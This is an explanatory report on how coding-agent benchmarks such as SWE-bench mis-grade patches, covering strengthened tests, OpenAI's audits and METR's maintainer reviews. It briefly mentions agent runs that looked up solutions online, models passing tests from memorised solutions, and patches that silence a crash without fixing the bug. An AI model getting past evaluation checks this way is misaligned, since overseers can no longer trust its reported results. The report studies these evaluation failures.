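One inadequate test came from seaborn, a plotting library. The task was to make a curve-fitting function handle missing data. The developers' fix drops every pair of *x* and *y* values in which either is missing. The patch from IBM's agent SWE-1.0 instead drops missing values from *x* and *y* separately, and raises an error if the two lists then have different lengths. In the original test, *x* and *y* were missing from the same rows, so the lengths matched and the patch passed. UTBoost added a test with a value missing only from *x*, which the patch fails.

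The researchers applied the method to patches from the December 2024 leaderboards and found 36 tasks with inadequate tests. Thirteen of these tasks are in both SWE-bench Lite and SWE-bench Verified.

| | SWE-bench Lite | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks with inadequate tests | 23 of 300 | 26 of 500 |
| Passing patches for those tasks | 599 | 584 |
| Patches that fail the added tests | 170 | 92 |
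| Patches that fail once the log parser is repaired | 64 | 79 |
| Wrongly passed patches in total | 176 | 169 |
| Agents whose rank changed | 18 of 44 | 11 of 45 |

The added tests rejected 28.4 per cent of the 599 Lite patches and 15.7 per cent of the 584 Verified patches. These rates cover only tasks already known to have inadequate tests, so they are weak evidence about passing patches in general. The total of 345 wrongly passed patches also includes those found through a different fault.

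SWE-bench determines which tests passed by running a short script, the parser, over the tests' text log. For some tests, Django prints the name on one line, then a description and the result on the next. The parser took the text before the result as the name, so it recorded one test under its description, "Regression for #9362". Such faults caused errors in the lists of required tests for more than half of the tasks in each subset.

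In Lite, repairing the parser exposed only six wrong patches that the added tests had not already caught. In Verified, it exposed 77, or 46 per cent of the total. Those 77 patches had failed tests that the developers had already written, but the benchmark's parser had misreported the results. GenProg's testing code had a similar problem distinguishing failures from passes.

The corrections had a small effect on scores. Amazon's agent had led the Verified leaderboard with 55.0 per cent, ahead of devlo with 54.2, and afterwards both had 53.6.

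### How SWE-ABS uses faulty variants of the reference patch

*SWE-ABS*, which shares two authors with *UTBoost*, uses a stronger model, GPT-5, and works in two stages. In the first, GPT-5 writes more tests based on the issue, the reference patch and the developers' tests. It then reviews its new tests and loosens any that depend on details of the reference patch, such as the exact wording of an error message.

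SWE-ABS also identifies the lines of code relevant to the patch. These are the changed lines and any lines in the same function or class that affect them, or are affected by them, through variables or conditions. It then finds which of these lines the new tests don't run and prompts GPT-5 to write tests that run them.

A test can run a faulty line without checking its result, so the second stage looks for errors that the tests would miss. For each task, GPT-5 writes up to two variants of the reference patch that are meant to be subtly wrong but still pass the developers' tests. Software testers call such variants *mutants*.

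For example, one task was to make the astronomy library Astropy accept `NO`, which marks a missing value in one type of data file, in any mix of upper and lower case. The reference patch converts the text to capitals before comparing it. A mutant accepts `NO` and `no` but not `No`, so it passes the developers' tests, which use only the first two. When a mutant also passes the first-stage tests, SWE-ABS has GPT-5 write a test that the mutant fails and the reference patch passes.

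Not every mutant is wrong. In one case GPT-5 described an error in the mutant it had written, but the code differed from the reference patch only by a missing comment. SWE-ABS therefore uses a majority vote of three model judgements to decide whether each mutant behaves differently from the reference patch. These votes agreed with human labels for 98 of 100 mutants. If a mutant judged to behave like the reference patch fails the new tests, SWE-ABS treats the tests as too strict and loosens them.

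This gives some protection against false rejection, but the mutants all start from the reference patch. An agent that has never seen that patch may write a correct solution that looks quite different, and it is hard to tell from the mutants whether the tests would accept it.

GPT-5's initial tests rejected at least one passing patch in 190 tasks. Adding tests for unreached lines raised the number only to 198, and tests based on mutants raised it to 251. Running more of the code helped much less than one might expect, as with the student programs in 2015.

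### Scores of the top 30 agents under the new tests

The researchers collected patches from the 30 highest-ranked agents on SWE-bench Verified at the end of 2025. The strengthened tests rejected 2,184 (19.78 per cent) of the 11,041 patches that had passed the original tests. The agents' resolution rates fell by 14.6 percentage points on average.

The leading agent, TRAE with the model Doubao-Seed-Code, fell from 78.8 to 62.2 per cent and from first place to fifth. Live-SWE-agent with Gemini 3 Pro Preview fell from 77.4 to 65.4 per cent but took first place. Much of the order survived, with a rank correlation of 0.82 between the old and new orders, where 1 would mean no change. All 30 agents changed rank, but small differences in score could change an agent's rank, because the original scores lay within 8.4 points of one another and four agents with identical scores had occupied ranks 22 to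 25.

UTBoost's tests rejected only 105 of the same patches, in 10 tasks. *SWE-ABS* presents the difference between 10 and 251 tasks as a 25-fold improvement. However, UTBoost had selected its tests because they exposed patches from 2024, and agents from 2025 may have made different mistakes. The gap may therefore reflect how quickly such tests go out of date as much as it reflects the difference between the two methods.

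The researchers also strengthened the tests for 150 tasks from SWE-bench Pro, using patches from 13 agents. In 97 of the tasks (64.7 per cent), at least one patch that had passed the original tests failed the new ones, compared with 50.2 per cent of tasks in Verified. The two rates are not quite comparable, because the Pro sample contained only tasks that at least one agent had passed, while the 500 Verified tasks include any that no agent had passed and so had no passing patches to reject. SWE-bench Pro was much harder for agents at the time, but its tests evidently had gaps too.

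### Whether the rejected patches were wrong

*SWE-ABS* describes all 2,184 rejected patches as incorrect, which is true only if the new tests never reject a correct patch. The researchers checked this in two ways.

They first inspected the tests for all 500 tasks and found 53 in which a new test depended on a peculiarity of the reference patch. In one, the testing tool pytest crashed when it tried to display binary values. The developers fixed the crash and, in the same line, shortened the displayed value to 42 characters. A new test required the output to be no longer than that, although the issue set no limit.

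The researchers counted the 2,184 rejected patches after rewriting or removing the faulty tests. They also report results without the 53 corrected tasks, which leaves 1,683 rejected patches, or 15.2 per cent of the 11,041. The corrected tasks therefore account for 501 of the rejected patches.

| | Tasks | Tasks with a rejected patch | Rejected patches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests needed correction | 53 | 45 (85%) | 501 |
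| Tests did not need correction | 447 | 206 (46%) | 1,683 |

The 53 tasks make up 11 per cent of the benchmark but account for 23 per cent of the rejections, even with corrected tests. Their original tests may have been unusually weak, their issues may leave many details open, or the corrected tests may still require some details specific to the reference patch.

The paper calls 53 out of 500 a false-negative rate of 10.6 per cent, but this is a share of tasks. A false-negative rate would usually be the share of *correct patches* that the tests reject, and calculating it would require someone to judge whether each patch is correct.

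For the second check, two of the researchers read 100 rejected patches and sorted them by type of error. They attributed 47 to faulty logic, 35 to incomplete fixes and the rest to smaller categories. The slides for the 2026 conference presentation of *SWE-ABS* give 46 and 29 per cent for the two main types, and a kappa of 0.67. Neither version has a category for patches that turned out to be correct. The kappa measures how well the two readers agreed on the type of error, so it can't show that the patches were wrong. When PatchDiff's researchers could answer "uncertain", they did so for 51 of 77 patches.

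The published examples vary in how convincing they are. One agent's patch to Sphinx, a documentation tool that has to turn parsed Python code back into text, is plainly wrong because it turned `A[()]` into `A[]`, which is not valid Python. In a Django task, the reference patch converts a database password to text before handing it to another program, and 25 patches skipped the conversion. They work for any password that is already text but fail a new test that uses a number. The issue, as *SWE-ABS* summarises it, doesn't mention numeric passwords, so an outside reviewer could reasonably have called these patches uncertain.

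*What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents* (2026) used a stricter rule when it strengthened the tests for SWE-Gym, a collection of training tasks. It discarded any new test that rejected the reference patch or any other patch that its model judges had not labelled wrong. Two of the researchers judged 15 of the patches labelled wrong, without seeing the labels. One judged 10 of them wrong and the other judged 12 wrong.

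If the same proportions held for SWE-ABS's 2,184 rejections, between 13 and 16 per cent of the 11,041 passing patches would be wrong, instead of nearly 20. Fifteen patches from another benchmark are a weak basis for a correction, but they suggest that a check without a "correct" option may have missed many false rejections.

TRAE's score of 62.2 per cent is therefore not its true rate of correct fixes. The new tests rejected some wrong patches and probably some correct ones, and they could not restore any correct patches that the original tests had rejected.

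### Whether stronger agents have a smaller share of wrong patches

Among the 30 agents, the strengthened tests rejected a slightly smaller share of passing patches from those with higher original scores: 18.5 per cent for the top ten, 19.8 per cent for the next ten and 21.2 per cent for the last ten. The share varied much more between individual agents, from 14 to 26 per cent, and the agent in eighth place had the lowest.

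*SWE-ABS* also has results for 29 entries that gave models only a basic command-line setup, with a wider range of scores. These are five of them:

| Model | Passing patches | Rejected by the new tests | Share rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 372 | 82 | 22% |
| GPT-5 | 325 | 82 | 25% |
| GPT-5 nano | 174 | 60 | 34% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 130 | 29 | 22% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 40 | 12 | 30% |

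The share of rejected patches was 21 to 23 per cent for the four highest-scoring entries and 27 to 30 per cent for the four lowest. Between these groups, the share did not fall steadily as scores rose, and gpt-oss-120b's share was as low as Claude 4.5 Opus's even though it passed barely a third as many tasks. Stronger models had a somewhat smaller share of rejected patches but many more in total, because they passed many more tasks.

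Even the stronger models' small advantage in share may not reflect more careful work. A weak model passes a different and mostly easier set of tasks, whose tests may be better or worse than average. The stronger models may also have seen the reference patches in training, which would make them more likely to pass the new tests because those tests use the reference patch as their standard.

### Tests that correct patches fail

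UTBoost and SWE-ABS looked for wrong patches among those that passed. In its February 2026 audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI instead investigated why its models kept failing certain tasks. It ran its o3 model 64 times on each task and selected 138 tasks (27.6 per cent of the benchmark) that o3 did not solve consistently. At least six experienced software engineers independently reviewed each selected task, and a further team checked any problem they reported.

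The reviewers found serious faults in 59.4 per cent of the tasks, which is 82 of the 138.

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded a particular implementation, such as a function named `get_annotation`.
- In 26 tasks, the tests checked for behaviour that the issue did not ask for.
- The other seven had miscellaneous faults.

A SymPy task illustrates the second group. A developer fixed three separate issues with one function in a single pull request. The benchmark describes only one of these issues to the model, but its tests cover all three. OpenAI's models often fixed the described issue but failed the tests for the other two.

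According to OpenAI's summary, the tests in at least 59.4 per cent of the audited tasks reject correct solutions. The detailed account describes the problem more broadly, as faults in the tests, the task description or both. When a test checks for a requirement that the description omits, the fault can be assigned to either, since adding the requirement to the description would make the test fair.

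### Why tasks chosen for failure cannot give an overall rate

The 59.4 per cent rate of faulty tasks applies to tasks chosen because a model often failed them, not to SWE-bench Verified as a whole. A test that rejects correct patches makes models fail, so choosing tasks this way also selects for faulty tests.

The audit does set a minimum. Even if the other 362 tasks are all sound, 82 of 500, or 16.4 per cent, have serious faults. That is already above the 5 to 10 per cent that Brand and Denain had estimated in 2025. To get from the minimum to the overall rate, one would need to know *s*, the share of all faulty tasks that ended up among the 138:

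overall share of faulty tasks = 16.4% / *s*.

The overall share is 16.4 per cent if all the faulty tasks were in the sample (*s* = 1), and about 33 per cent if only half were. OpenAI could have estimated *s* by reviewing a sample of the tasks that o3 solved consistently, but it did not.

o3 could well have solved some of the faulty tasks, because a model can pass an unfair test by a lucky guess or from memory. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. One was a Django task whose tests require a parameter, `edit_only`, that the task description does not explicitly ask for. In its reasoning, GPT-5.2 wrote from memory that Django had added this parameter around version 4.1.

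Choosing failed tasks has the opposite effect on weak tests, making them less likely to enter the sample, because a task looks solved when a wrong patch passes. The 59.4 per cent figure therefore does not measure how often SWE-bench Verified accepts wrong patches, and it does not conflict with the findings of *SWE-ABS*. A benchmark can both reject correct patches and accept wrong ones. So can a single task, for example if its tests require a particular function name but hardly check what the function does.

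False rejections are also easy to mistake for failures by the model. *From Dead Code and Static Requirements to Working Engines* (2026) reports 28 defects that the researchers found in their own grading code while building a benchmark in which agents rebuild old software. Twenty-four rejected correct work and two accepted incorrect work. The researchers had at first blamed the model in all but one case.

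### The audit of SWE-bench Pro

OpenAI had recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement. The best models' pass rate on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI published a second audit, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, and withdrew the recommendation.

This time an automatic filter examined the instructions, tests and models' attempts for all 731 tasks in the public set, and flagged 286 tasks as possibly broken. The flagged tasks then went through two reviews. In the first, several runs of an agent based on Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, investigated each task in its repository, and a researcher made the final decision. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4 per cent of the public set. In the second, five software engineers reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken, or 34.1 per cent. OpenAI's estimate of about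 30 per cent lies between the two.

Because the filter covered every public task, this estimate can reasonably describe the whole public benchmark, unlike the 59.4 per cent for Verified. It is calculated as if all 445 unflagged tasks were sound, so any broken tasks that the filter missed would raise it. The estimate could also be too high, because the engineers reviewed only flagged tasks. OpenAI does not report giving them any unflagged tasks for comparison, which would have shown how readily they call an ordinary task broken. The SWE-Gym researchers did include 30 such controls, and one reviewer found a problem in three of them and the other in one.

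"Broken" also covers faults that push scores in opposite directions. Overly strict tests, missing requirements and misleading instructions make correct work fail, while tests with low coverage let incomplete work pass. The engineers most often chose low coverage as the main fault for 9.4 per cent of the benchmark; in the agent-assisted review, the figure was 4.1 per cent.

Subtracting those tasks leaves roughly a quarter of the benchmark with faults that could make correct patches fail. If no fair attempt could pass any of these faulty tasks, the highest legitimate score would be about 75 per cent, but the best models had reached 80.3 per cent. Models must therefore be able to pass some of them, by guessing what the tests expect, by remembering the solution, or because the fault is less serious than the label implies.

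OpenAI was auditing tests used to evaluate its own models, and both audits give reasons to blame the benchmark for some of those models' failures. OpenAI also has a competitive motive. The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* points out that a benchmark whose solutions have leaked can make rivals, particularly open-source models, look better. But some of the findings went against OpenAI's interests. It reported that its own GPT-5.2 had memorised solutions, and the second audit reversed OpenAI's own advice and identified weak tests that would have inflated its models' scores. Anyone can also check OpenAI's published examples against the public tasks.

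A less formal audit by someone outside the company gives some support. The day after OpenAI first recommended SWE-bench Pro, a LessWrong post, *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, reported on 100 tasks that its author had chosen at random, regardless of whether models had failed them, and reviewed with Claude's help. The tests' most common fault was being too lenient. For example, one task requires registration to work with an invitation but no email address, but both of its tests supply an email address.

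Another task's tests require a wrong answer. The program flipt had a condition meaning "is not one of" that behaved like "is one of". The developers later corrected this, but the benchmark uses tests from before the correction. Those tests require the condition to return "false" for the number 3 and a list that doesn't contain 3, so an agent that implements the condition correctly fails. A review by one person with one model is weak evidence of how common such faults are, but these two are easy to verify.

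### Patches by models released in 2026

Audits of patches by models released in 2026 are hard to find. The patches in *SWE-ABS* date from 2025 or earlier. METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), in which project maintainers reviewed agents' patches, covers agents only up to mid or late 2025. The labels on the 82,579 patches that Lu and colleagues collected come from the official tests, so they don't show which passing patches are wrong. OpenAI's second audit used models' attempts at SWE-bench Pro to assess the tasks, not the patches.

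The main exception comes from Datacurve, which released its own coding benchmark, DeepSWE, in May 2026. Datacurve took 30 random tasks from each of DeepSWE and SWE-bench Pro and had ten configurations of leading models attempt each task three times, according to ProPakistani's *New Benchmark Ends Competition Among Leading AI Models* (2026). SWE-bench Pro's tests gave the wrong verdict on about a third of the attempts that Datacurve reviewed, according to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*.

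A news digest, goargulaainews.web.app (2026), breaks this down into wrong patches accepted (8.5 per cent) and correct patches rejected (24 per cent). The two figures add up to about a third, so both are probably shares of all the attempts reviewed. In that case, more than 8.5 per cent of the *passing* patches would be wrong. If half of the attempts passed, for example, the share would be 17 per cent, not far from the rate in *SWE-ABS*.

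Datacurve had an obvious interest in finding fault with a competitor, and it reported error rates near zero for its own benchmark. The digest advises only medium confidence in the results until someone independent reproduces them.

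## Project maintainers review agents' test-passing patches

The PatchDiff researchers could not judge most of the patches they sampled because they didn't know what the projects' developers wanted. A project's maintainers, the developers who decide which changes go into its code, are more likely to know. They also apply standards that aren't written in the issues or tests.

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, published a study in which four maintainers reviewed coding agents' patches. METR estimates that maintainers would reject roughly half of the patches that pass SWE-bench Verified's tests. This estimate includes both patches that are wrong and patches that work but fall short of the project's code standards.

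### How the maintainers reviewed the patches

Two of the maintainers work on scikit-learn, one on Sphinx and one on pytest. METR recruited them by cold email and paid them by the hour, with a bonus if their peers rated their reviews highly. The three projects supply 95 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified, and the models' pass rates on those 95 were close to their rates on the whole benchmark.

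The patches came from Epoch AI's earlier runs with five models, from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The maintainers reviewed 296 patches, including 265 that had passed the benchmark's tests and 31 that had failed. In its main analysis, METR uses only the 265 and assumes that a maintainer would reject any patch that failed.

The maintainers saw each patch as a pull request in a private GitHub copy of the project, restored to its state before the fix. METR did not tell them whether a person or a model had written it, though they may sometimes have guessed from the style. They had no continuous integration (the automatic tests and style checks that normally run on every proposed change) because METR could not keep it running on such old versions. METR instead told them that the patches had passed an automated grader, which may have made them less inclined to look for functional faults.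 It also asked them to ignore missing tests, a common reason to send a patch back.

The maintainers could accept a patch or request changes. If they requested changes, they gave the main reason:

- *core functionality*, if the patch did not properly resolve the issue or had bugs;
- *breaks other code*, if it damaged something unrelated;
- *code quality*, if it was verbose, ignored the project's conventions or had similar faults.

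The maintainers also rated how close each patch was to being mergeable, from 0 to 100 per cent. Because several models had attempted the same issue, METR sent out the patches in waves, each with no more than one patch per issue. It found no sign that the maintainers became stricter or more lenient in later waves.

METR split the scikit-learn patches at random between that project's two maintainers, and the other projects had one maintainer each. METR therefore could not measure how often two maintainers would agree, whereas Le and colleagues had such a measure for their outside developers. METR estimated the noise in the decisions another way.

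### A baseline from patches the projects had already merged

The maintainers also received 47 reference patches, mixed in with the agents' patches. These were a random half of the developers' own fixes for the 95 tasks. All had passed the tests and been merged by the projects, but the maintainers would now merge only 68 per cent of them. Most of the refusals were probably over small problems, since the reference patches scored 90 per cent for progress on average, and about 85 per cent scored 80 or more.

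METR treats 68 per cent as the best score that anyone could expect from this review, and divides the agents' merge rates by it. Before the adjustment, the average gap between the share of tasks passed and the share merged was 34.9 percentage points. After it, the gap was 24.2 points, with a standard error of 2.7. Those two gaps imply the following averages across the five models:

| | Per 100 tasks | Share of passing patches |
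|---|---|---|
| Patch passes the tests | 58 | 100% |
| Maintainer would merge it | 23 | 40% |
| Maintainer would merge it, divided by 0.68 | 33 | 58% |

The maintainers thus rejected about 60 per cent of the passing patches, or about 42 per cent after the adjustment. METR's "roughly half" loosely describes the adjusted figure. LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) reports that they rejected between half and two-thirds, depending on the model, which matches the rates before adjustment.

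Whether dividing by 0.68 is fair depends on why the maintainers refused the developers' patches. Let *g* be the share of passing patches that deserve merging, *s* the probability that a maintainer merges a deserving patch, and *a* the probability that a maintainer merges an undeserving one. The observed merge rate is then

*m* = *gs* + (1 − *g*)*a*, so *g* = (*m* − *a*) / (*s* − *a*).

METR's adjustment assumes that maintainers accept 68 per cent of good patches (*s* = 0.68) and no bad ones (*a* = 0). If they also accepted one bad patch in ten, the estimated share of good patches, *g*, would fall from 58 per cent to about half.

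The adjustment also assumes that all 47 reference patches deserved merging. Some of them are years old, and a project's standards can rise. If some of the refusals were sound by today's standards, dividing by 0.68 overstates the agents' results. But maintainers may have accepted some patches because they recognised them as fixes from their own project, in which case the true baseline is lower and the agents' scores should be adjusted further upward. The study cannot show which effect is stronger.

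A baseline from 47 patches is also imprecise. With sampling error alone, it could be anywhere from about 55 to 81 per cent, which would make the adjusted gap between 16 and 30 points. METR's standard error leaves out this uncertainty. It also treats the patches as independent, although the models attempted the same tasks and only four people made the decisions. The gap is too large for these problems to account for all of it, but its size is much less certain than the figure of 24.2 points suggests.

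The adjusted gap was in the same direction for each project, at 18.3 points for scikit-learn, 23.3 for Sphinx and 43.1 for pytest. One person reviewed all the pytest patches, so nobody can tell whether pytest has stricter standards or a stricter reviewer.

The maintainers' progress ratings provide a check that depends less on their final decisions. Counting a patch as successful if it passes the tests and scores more than 80 per cent for progress reduces the unadjusted gap from 34.9 to 23.8 points. About a third of the original gap therefore seems to come from patches that the maintainers rejected but considered nearly ready.

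### Incorrect patches and unmergeable ones

A correct patch can still be unfit to merge. If a calendar project already has an `is_leap_year` function and an agent fixes the length of February by writing out the full leap-year rule again, a maintainer could reasonably ask it to use the existing function. Of METR's three reasons for refusal, only failing at core functionality and breaking other code imply that a patch is wrong.

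In METR's earlier *Research Update* (2025), an agent running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet attempted 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. One task was to write a function that cuts text by visible characters, so that an emoji made of several codes counts as one. The agent's code passed all the human-written tests, and METR's reviewers judged it functionally identical to the developers' version. They still considered it unmergeable because it lacked adequate tests and documentation, broke formatting rules and did not use an existing function for counting the characters. They estimated that a person could fix all this in 15 minutes.

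In that study, 38 per cent of the agent's attempts passed the tests. METR's own staff reviewed 15 patches, one for each of 15 tasks, and found none of them mergeable. Four of the 15 had passed the tests. All four lacked adequate tests of their own, three had poor documentation, three had formatting or typing problems, and two had other quality problems. Just one had a fault in its core functionality, so the other three were correct but still not mergeable.

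The 2025 and 2026 results are compatible, even though the 2025 result looks much worse. Missing tests alone would have been enough to reject all four passing patches in 2025, whereas METR told the 2026 maintainers to overlook missing tests. The 2025 tasks were also far larger, with developers' fixes averaging over 500 changed lines, compared with about 17 in 2026. And with only four passing patches, a true merge rate of 40 per cent could easily produce no successes. A caveat posted with METR's LessWrong announcement of the 2025 results also warned against taking the absolute numbers too seriously.

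For the 2026 study, METR's discussion compares the reasons for refusal from one model to the next.

| Model | Passing patches reviewed | How its results differed |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30 | Earliest model in the study |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 51 | Many more patches merged than for 3.5 Sonnet, but also more refused over core functionality |
| Claude Opus 4 | 60 | Hardly more merged than for 3.7 Sonnet, but many tasks moved from failing the tests to failing only on code quality |
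| GPT-5 | 61 | Much weaker on code quality than the Anthropic models |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 63 | Mainly better code quality than Opus 4 |

Claude 3.7 Sonnet's gain on the benchmark therefore included additional patches that a maintainer considered wrong. But if the maintainers judged those patches correctly, Opus 4 fixed more issues than Claude 3.7 Sonnet and deserved its higher score, even though maintainers would have merged hardly any more of its patches.

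The verdicts on correctness are less firm than those in the audit of GenProg, where every wrong patch came with a test that exposed it. METR's maintainers knew their projects well, but each verdict of "core functionality" depends on one person's reading of the code, without the project's usual automatic checks. The maintainers may have missed bugs or reported ones that didn't exist. Each refusal also lists only one main reason, so a patch labelled "code quality" could have had a smaller functional fault too.

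Press reports did not clearly distinguish between the two kinds of refusal. LeadDev concluded that the benchmark inflates models' ability to deliver "safe, error-free code", although many of the refused patches may have contained no error. The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected* listed the separate reasons but stressed functional errors, which it called "a meaningful chunk" of the refusals without giving a number. By contrast, Simon Ritter of the Java company Azul, whom LeadDev interviewed, noted that maintainers rarely refused a patch for breaking other code, and he attributed many of the quality complaints to personal opinion.

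METR's "half" is therefore not comparable with the 11 per cent of passing patches that Wang, Pradel and Liu estimated to be wrong, or with the 20 per cent that failed the strengthened tests of *SWE-ABS*. Those two figures measure whether the program behaves properly. A comparable figure from METR would count only the refusals over core functionality and broken code, so it would be lower than half.

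### Patches that the tests may have wrongly failed

METR assumed that maintainers would refuse every patch that failed the tests, which amounts to assuming that the tests never reject a correct patch. It justified this partly by citing the screening that produced SWE-bench Verified, but OpenAI had reported a month earlier that many of the tests it audited still reject correct solutions.

METR's own check used the 31 failing patches, which covered 27 issues. For one issue (3.7 per cent), the tests had rejected patches that a maintainer would merge. Correcting for that rate barely changes the results. But METR acknowledges that the 31 patches were not a random sample, since they came from a pilot and a later spot check. One case in 27 is also compatible with a true rate as high as 19 per cent. About 42 of every 100 attempts failed the tests, so that rate would mean eight more mergeable patches,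 or nearly 12 after dividing by 0.68, which would halve the adjusted gap.

The estimate that maintainers would refuse 42 per cent of *passing* patches does not depend on this assumption, so it is the safer figure for deciding how far to trust a patch that has passed. The gap in points is more useful for judging how many tasks an agent can really complete.

### Whether the gap is growing

METR also fitted straight lines to the models' scores by release date. After adjustment, the line for maintainers' scores rises 9.6 percentage points a year more slowly than the line for benchmark scores, with a standard error of 5.5. The difference is significant only at the 10 per cent level, and METR calls it weak evidence.

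The result depends on which data are included and whether the 68 per cent adjustment is applied. Leaving out GPT-5, which was not the leading model on release, reduces the difference to 4.1 points a year with a standard error of 12.1, which is indistinguishable from zero. For scikit-learn alone, the gap narrows over time. Without the adjustment, the difference is 15.5 points a year with a standard error of 4.6. That looks much more solid, but only because the adjustment, which divides by 0.68, makes the maintainers' line steeper and so shrinks the difference.

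The gap between the pass rate and the merge rate could widen even if passing patches were not getting worse. Between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude Sonnet 4.5, the pass rate on these tasks rose from about 32 to 66 per cent. If maintainers had merged 58 per cent of passing patches throughout, the merge rate would have risen from 19 to 38 per cent and the gap from 13 to 28 points. Over those 15 months, the gap would have grown by about 11 points a year, slightly faster than METR found. The data are therefore not evidence that later models' passing patches are less likely to be mergeable than earlier models'.

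Entropic Thoughts' blog post *Are LLMs not getting better?* drew a stronger conclusion from the same merge rates, inferring that language models had not improved at programming for over a year. It fitted several curves, each time leaving out one model and predicting its merge rate from the other four. A flat line had the lowest mean squared error, 0.0100, compared with 0.0129 for a rising line.

Those errors amount to typical misses of 10 and 11 percentage points, a trivial difference with only five models. The method also favours a flat line, because leaving out the first or last model forces the rising line to extrapolate. And because a merge rate measures more than programming ability, it can stay flat even when correctness improves. Opus 4 passed the tests on nine more tasks than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, largely with patches that maintainers faulted only on quality. In replies to *Are LLMs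 not getting better?*, readers added that METR had mixed flagship models with cheaper ones, and had stopped just before what many users considered a jump in quality with Opus 4.5 and 4.6.

METR also converted the results into *time horizons*. A model's time horizon is how long a person takes to do tasks that the model completes half the time. Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon was about 50 minutes when judged by the tests and 8 minutes when judged by the maintainers. For GPT-5, it was 39 minutes and 2 minutes, a much larger ratio that probably reflects GPT-5's weaker code quality. Most tasks in SWE-bench Verified are of similar length, so these figures extrapolate beyond the data. METR considers them reliable enough to show that the tests overstate how long a task an agent can finish to a maintainer's satisfaction, but not whether the overstatement is growing.

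### One attempt, without feedback

The agents submitted each patch once and got no feedback from the maintainers. Developers normally revise and resubmit a pull request when a reviewer asks for changes. The reference patches had already been through this process, so METR warns against treating the comparison as a contest between people and AI. The Decoder also goes too far in reporting that about half of the passing patches would "never" get merged, because the maintainers said only that they would not merge them as submitted.

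Many of the faults might disappear with a second attempt or better instructions. In the 2025 study, METR estimated that the four passing patches needed 26 minutes of human work on average, about a third of the time the original tasks had taken. METR does not claim that the agents are incapable of writing mergeable code. According to The Decoder, Joel Becker, one of the 2026 study's authors, has argued that gaps of this size close quickly when capabilities double every three to six months. He may be right, but his argument assumes that mergeability improves about as fast as other capabilities, and the study's trend data are too weak to establish that.

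Merge rates in ordinary use are much higher. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) followed 567 pull requests that developers had made with Claude Code, a coding agent, in 157 open-source projects. Maintainers eventually merged 83.8 per cent of them. This is consistent with METR's result, because METR measured what the agent produced alone, whereas these developers chose which jobs to give the agent, often refactoring, documentation or tests, and could improve the code before and after submitting it.

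### Later models and mergeability benchmarks

No one appears to have repeated METR's review with a model later than Claude Sonnet 4.5. The closest successors are benchmarks meant to turn maintainers' standards into rules a computer can apply.

*Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark from Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin. More than 20 open-source developers wrote 150 tasks for projects they maintain, spending over 40 hours on each. For every task, they divided the requirements into *blockers*, which a patch must meet before they would merge it, and less important points of quality. Ordinary tests check behaviour, and a language model judges qualities such as readability. A patch that misses any blocker scores zero, and other patches receive a weighted score.

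In June 2026, the best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 34.3 per cent on the hundred hardest tasks. By September, Anthropic had reported 54.4 per cent for Claude Opus 5.5 on the corresponding set in version 1.1, according to CodeSOTA (2026). The two scores are not strictly comparable, because version 1.1 gives zero to runs that unfairly looked up solutions online (Epoch AI, *FrontierCode 1.1*) and the later score comes from the model's own developer. Still, an increase of 20 points in a few months suggests that METR's merge rates are out of date.

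Another benchmark, Senior SWE-Bench, reports a "tasteful solve rate". In July, Snorkel AI (2026) reported the same rate, 34.7 per cent (33 tasks), for Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. All three models succeeded on only 13 of the same tasks, while at least one succeeded on 55.

Neither result measures how many test-passing patches a maintainer would refuse, and a patch that fails FrontierCode is not necessarily wrong. One of its tasks is to send every warning in a program through a new function, `LOG_WARNING()`. Opus 4.8 consistently used the function for the first line of a long warning and printed the remaining lines directly to the error stream. The output is identical to what the maintainer wanted, but if someone later changed where `LOG_WARNING()` sends its messages, the remaining lines would still go to the error stream. The maintainer had made this a blocker, so the patch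 scores zero even though it currently behaves correctly.

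## Audits outside SWE-bench: crashes, vulnerabilities and bugs at Google

Most of the evidence about coding agents so far comes from SWE-bench and its Python projects. Other researchers have checked patches written to fix bugs in the Linux kernel, vulnerabilities in C, Go and Rust programs, and bugs at Google. For many of these bugs, a patch passes if the program no longer crashes.

### Why a stopped crash is weak evidence

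Many of these bugs come from fuzzers like the one that Opad uses. A fuzzer's report gives an input that causes a crash and the functions running at the time, but not what the program should have done. A crash test checks only that the patched program does not crash on *x*, usually for a single *x*, whereas an ordinary test checks that *P′*(*x*) = *f*(*x*). If the February function crashed on 2024, a patch that made it return 0 for every year would pass.

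Opad used crashes to reject patches. This is safer than accepting patches because they don't crash, since a new crash is usually a fault, but a program that doesn't crash could be doing almost anything. Crash tests also favour the deletions that GenProg relied on, because deleted code can't crash.

*Outrunning LLM Cutoffs* (Huang, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) describes three ways in which agents' patches for the Linux kernel stopped a crash without repairing the defect. Some patches made the function return early, skipping the faulty code. Some replaced a bad value with a valid one and continued when the function should have reported an error. Others stopped the crash but left related data or error handling inconsistent.

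*PatchBench* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from mruby, a small implementation of the Ruby language. Its compiler passes up to 14 arguments to a function separately and packs 15 or more into an array. Because of a wrong constant, it left one kind of 15-argument call unpacked. The part of mruby that runs the compiled code then treated an ordinary value as an array and read memory it shouldn't have. The developers corrected the compiler. An agent instead added a check where the crash occurred, to confirm that the first argument was an array. This stops the reported crash, but similar calls still crash in other routines. If the first argument happens to be an array, the check passes and the program silently uses the wrong arguments.

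### Linux kernel patches checked by hand

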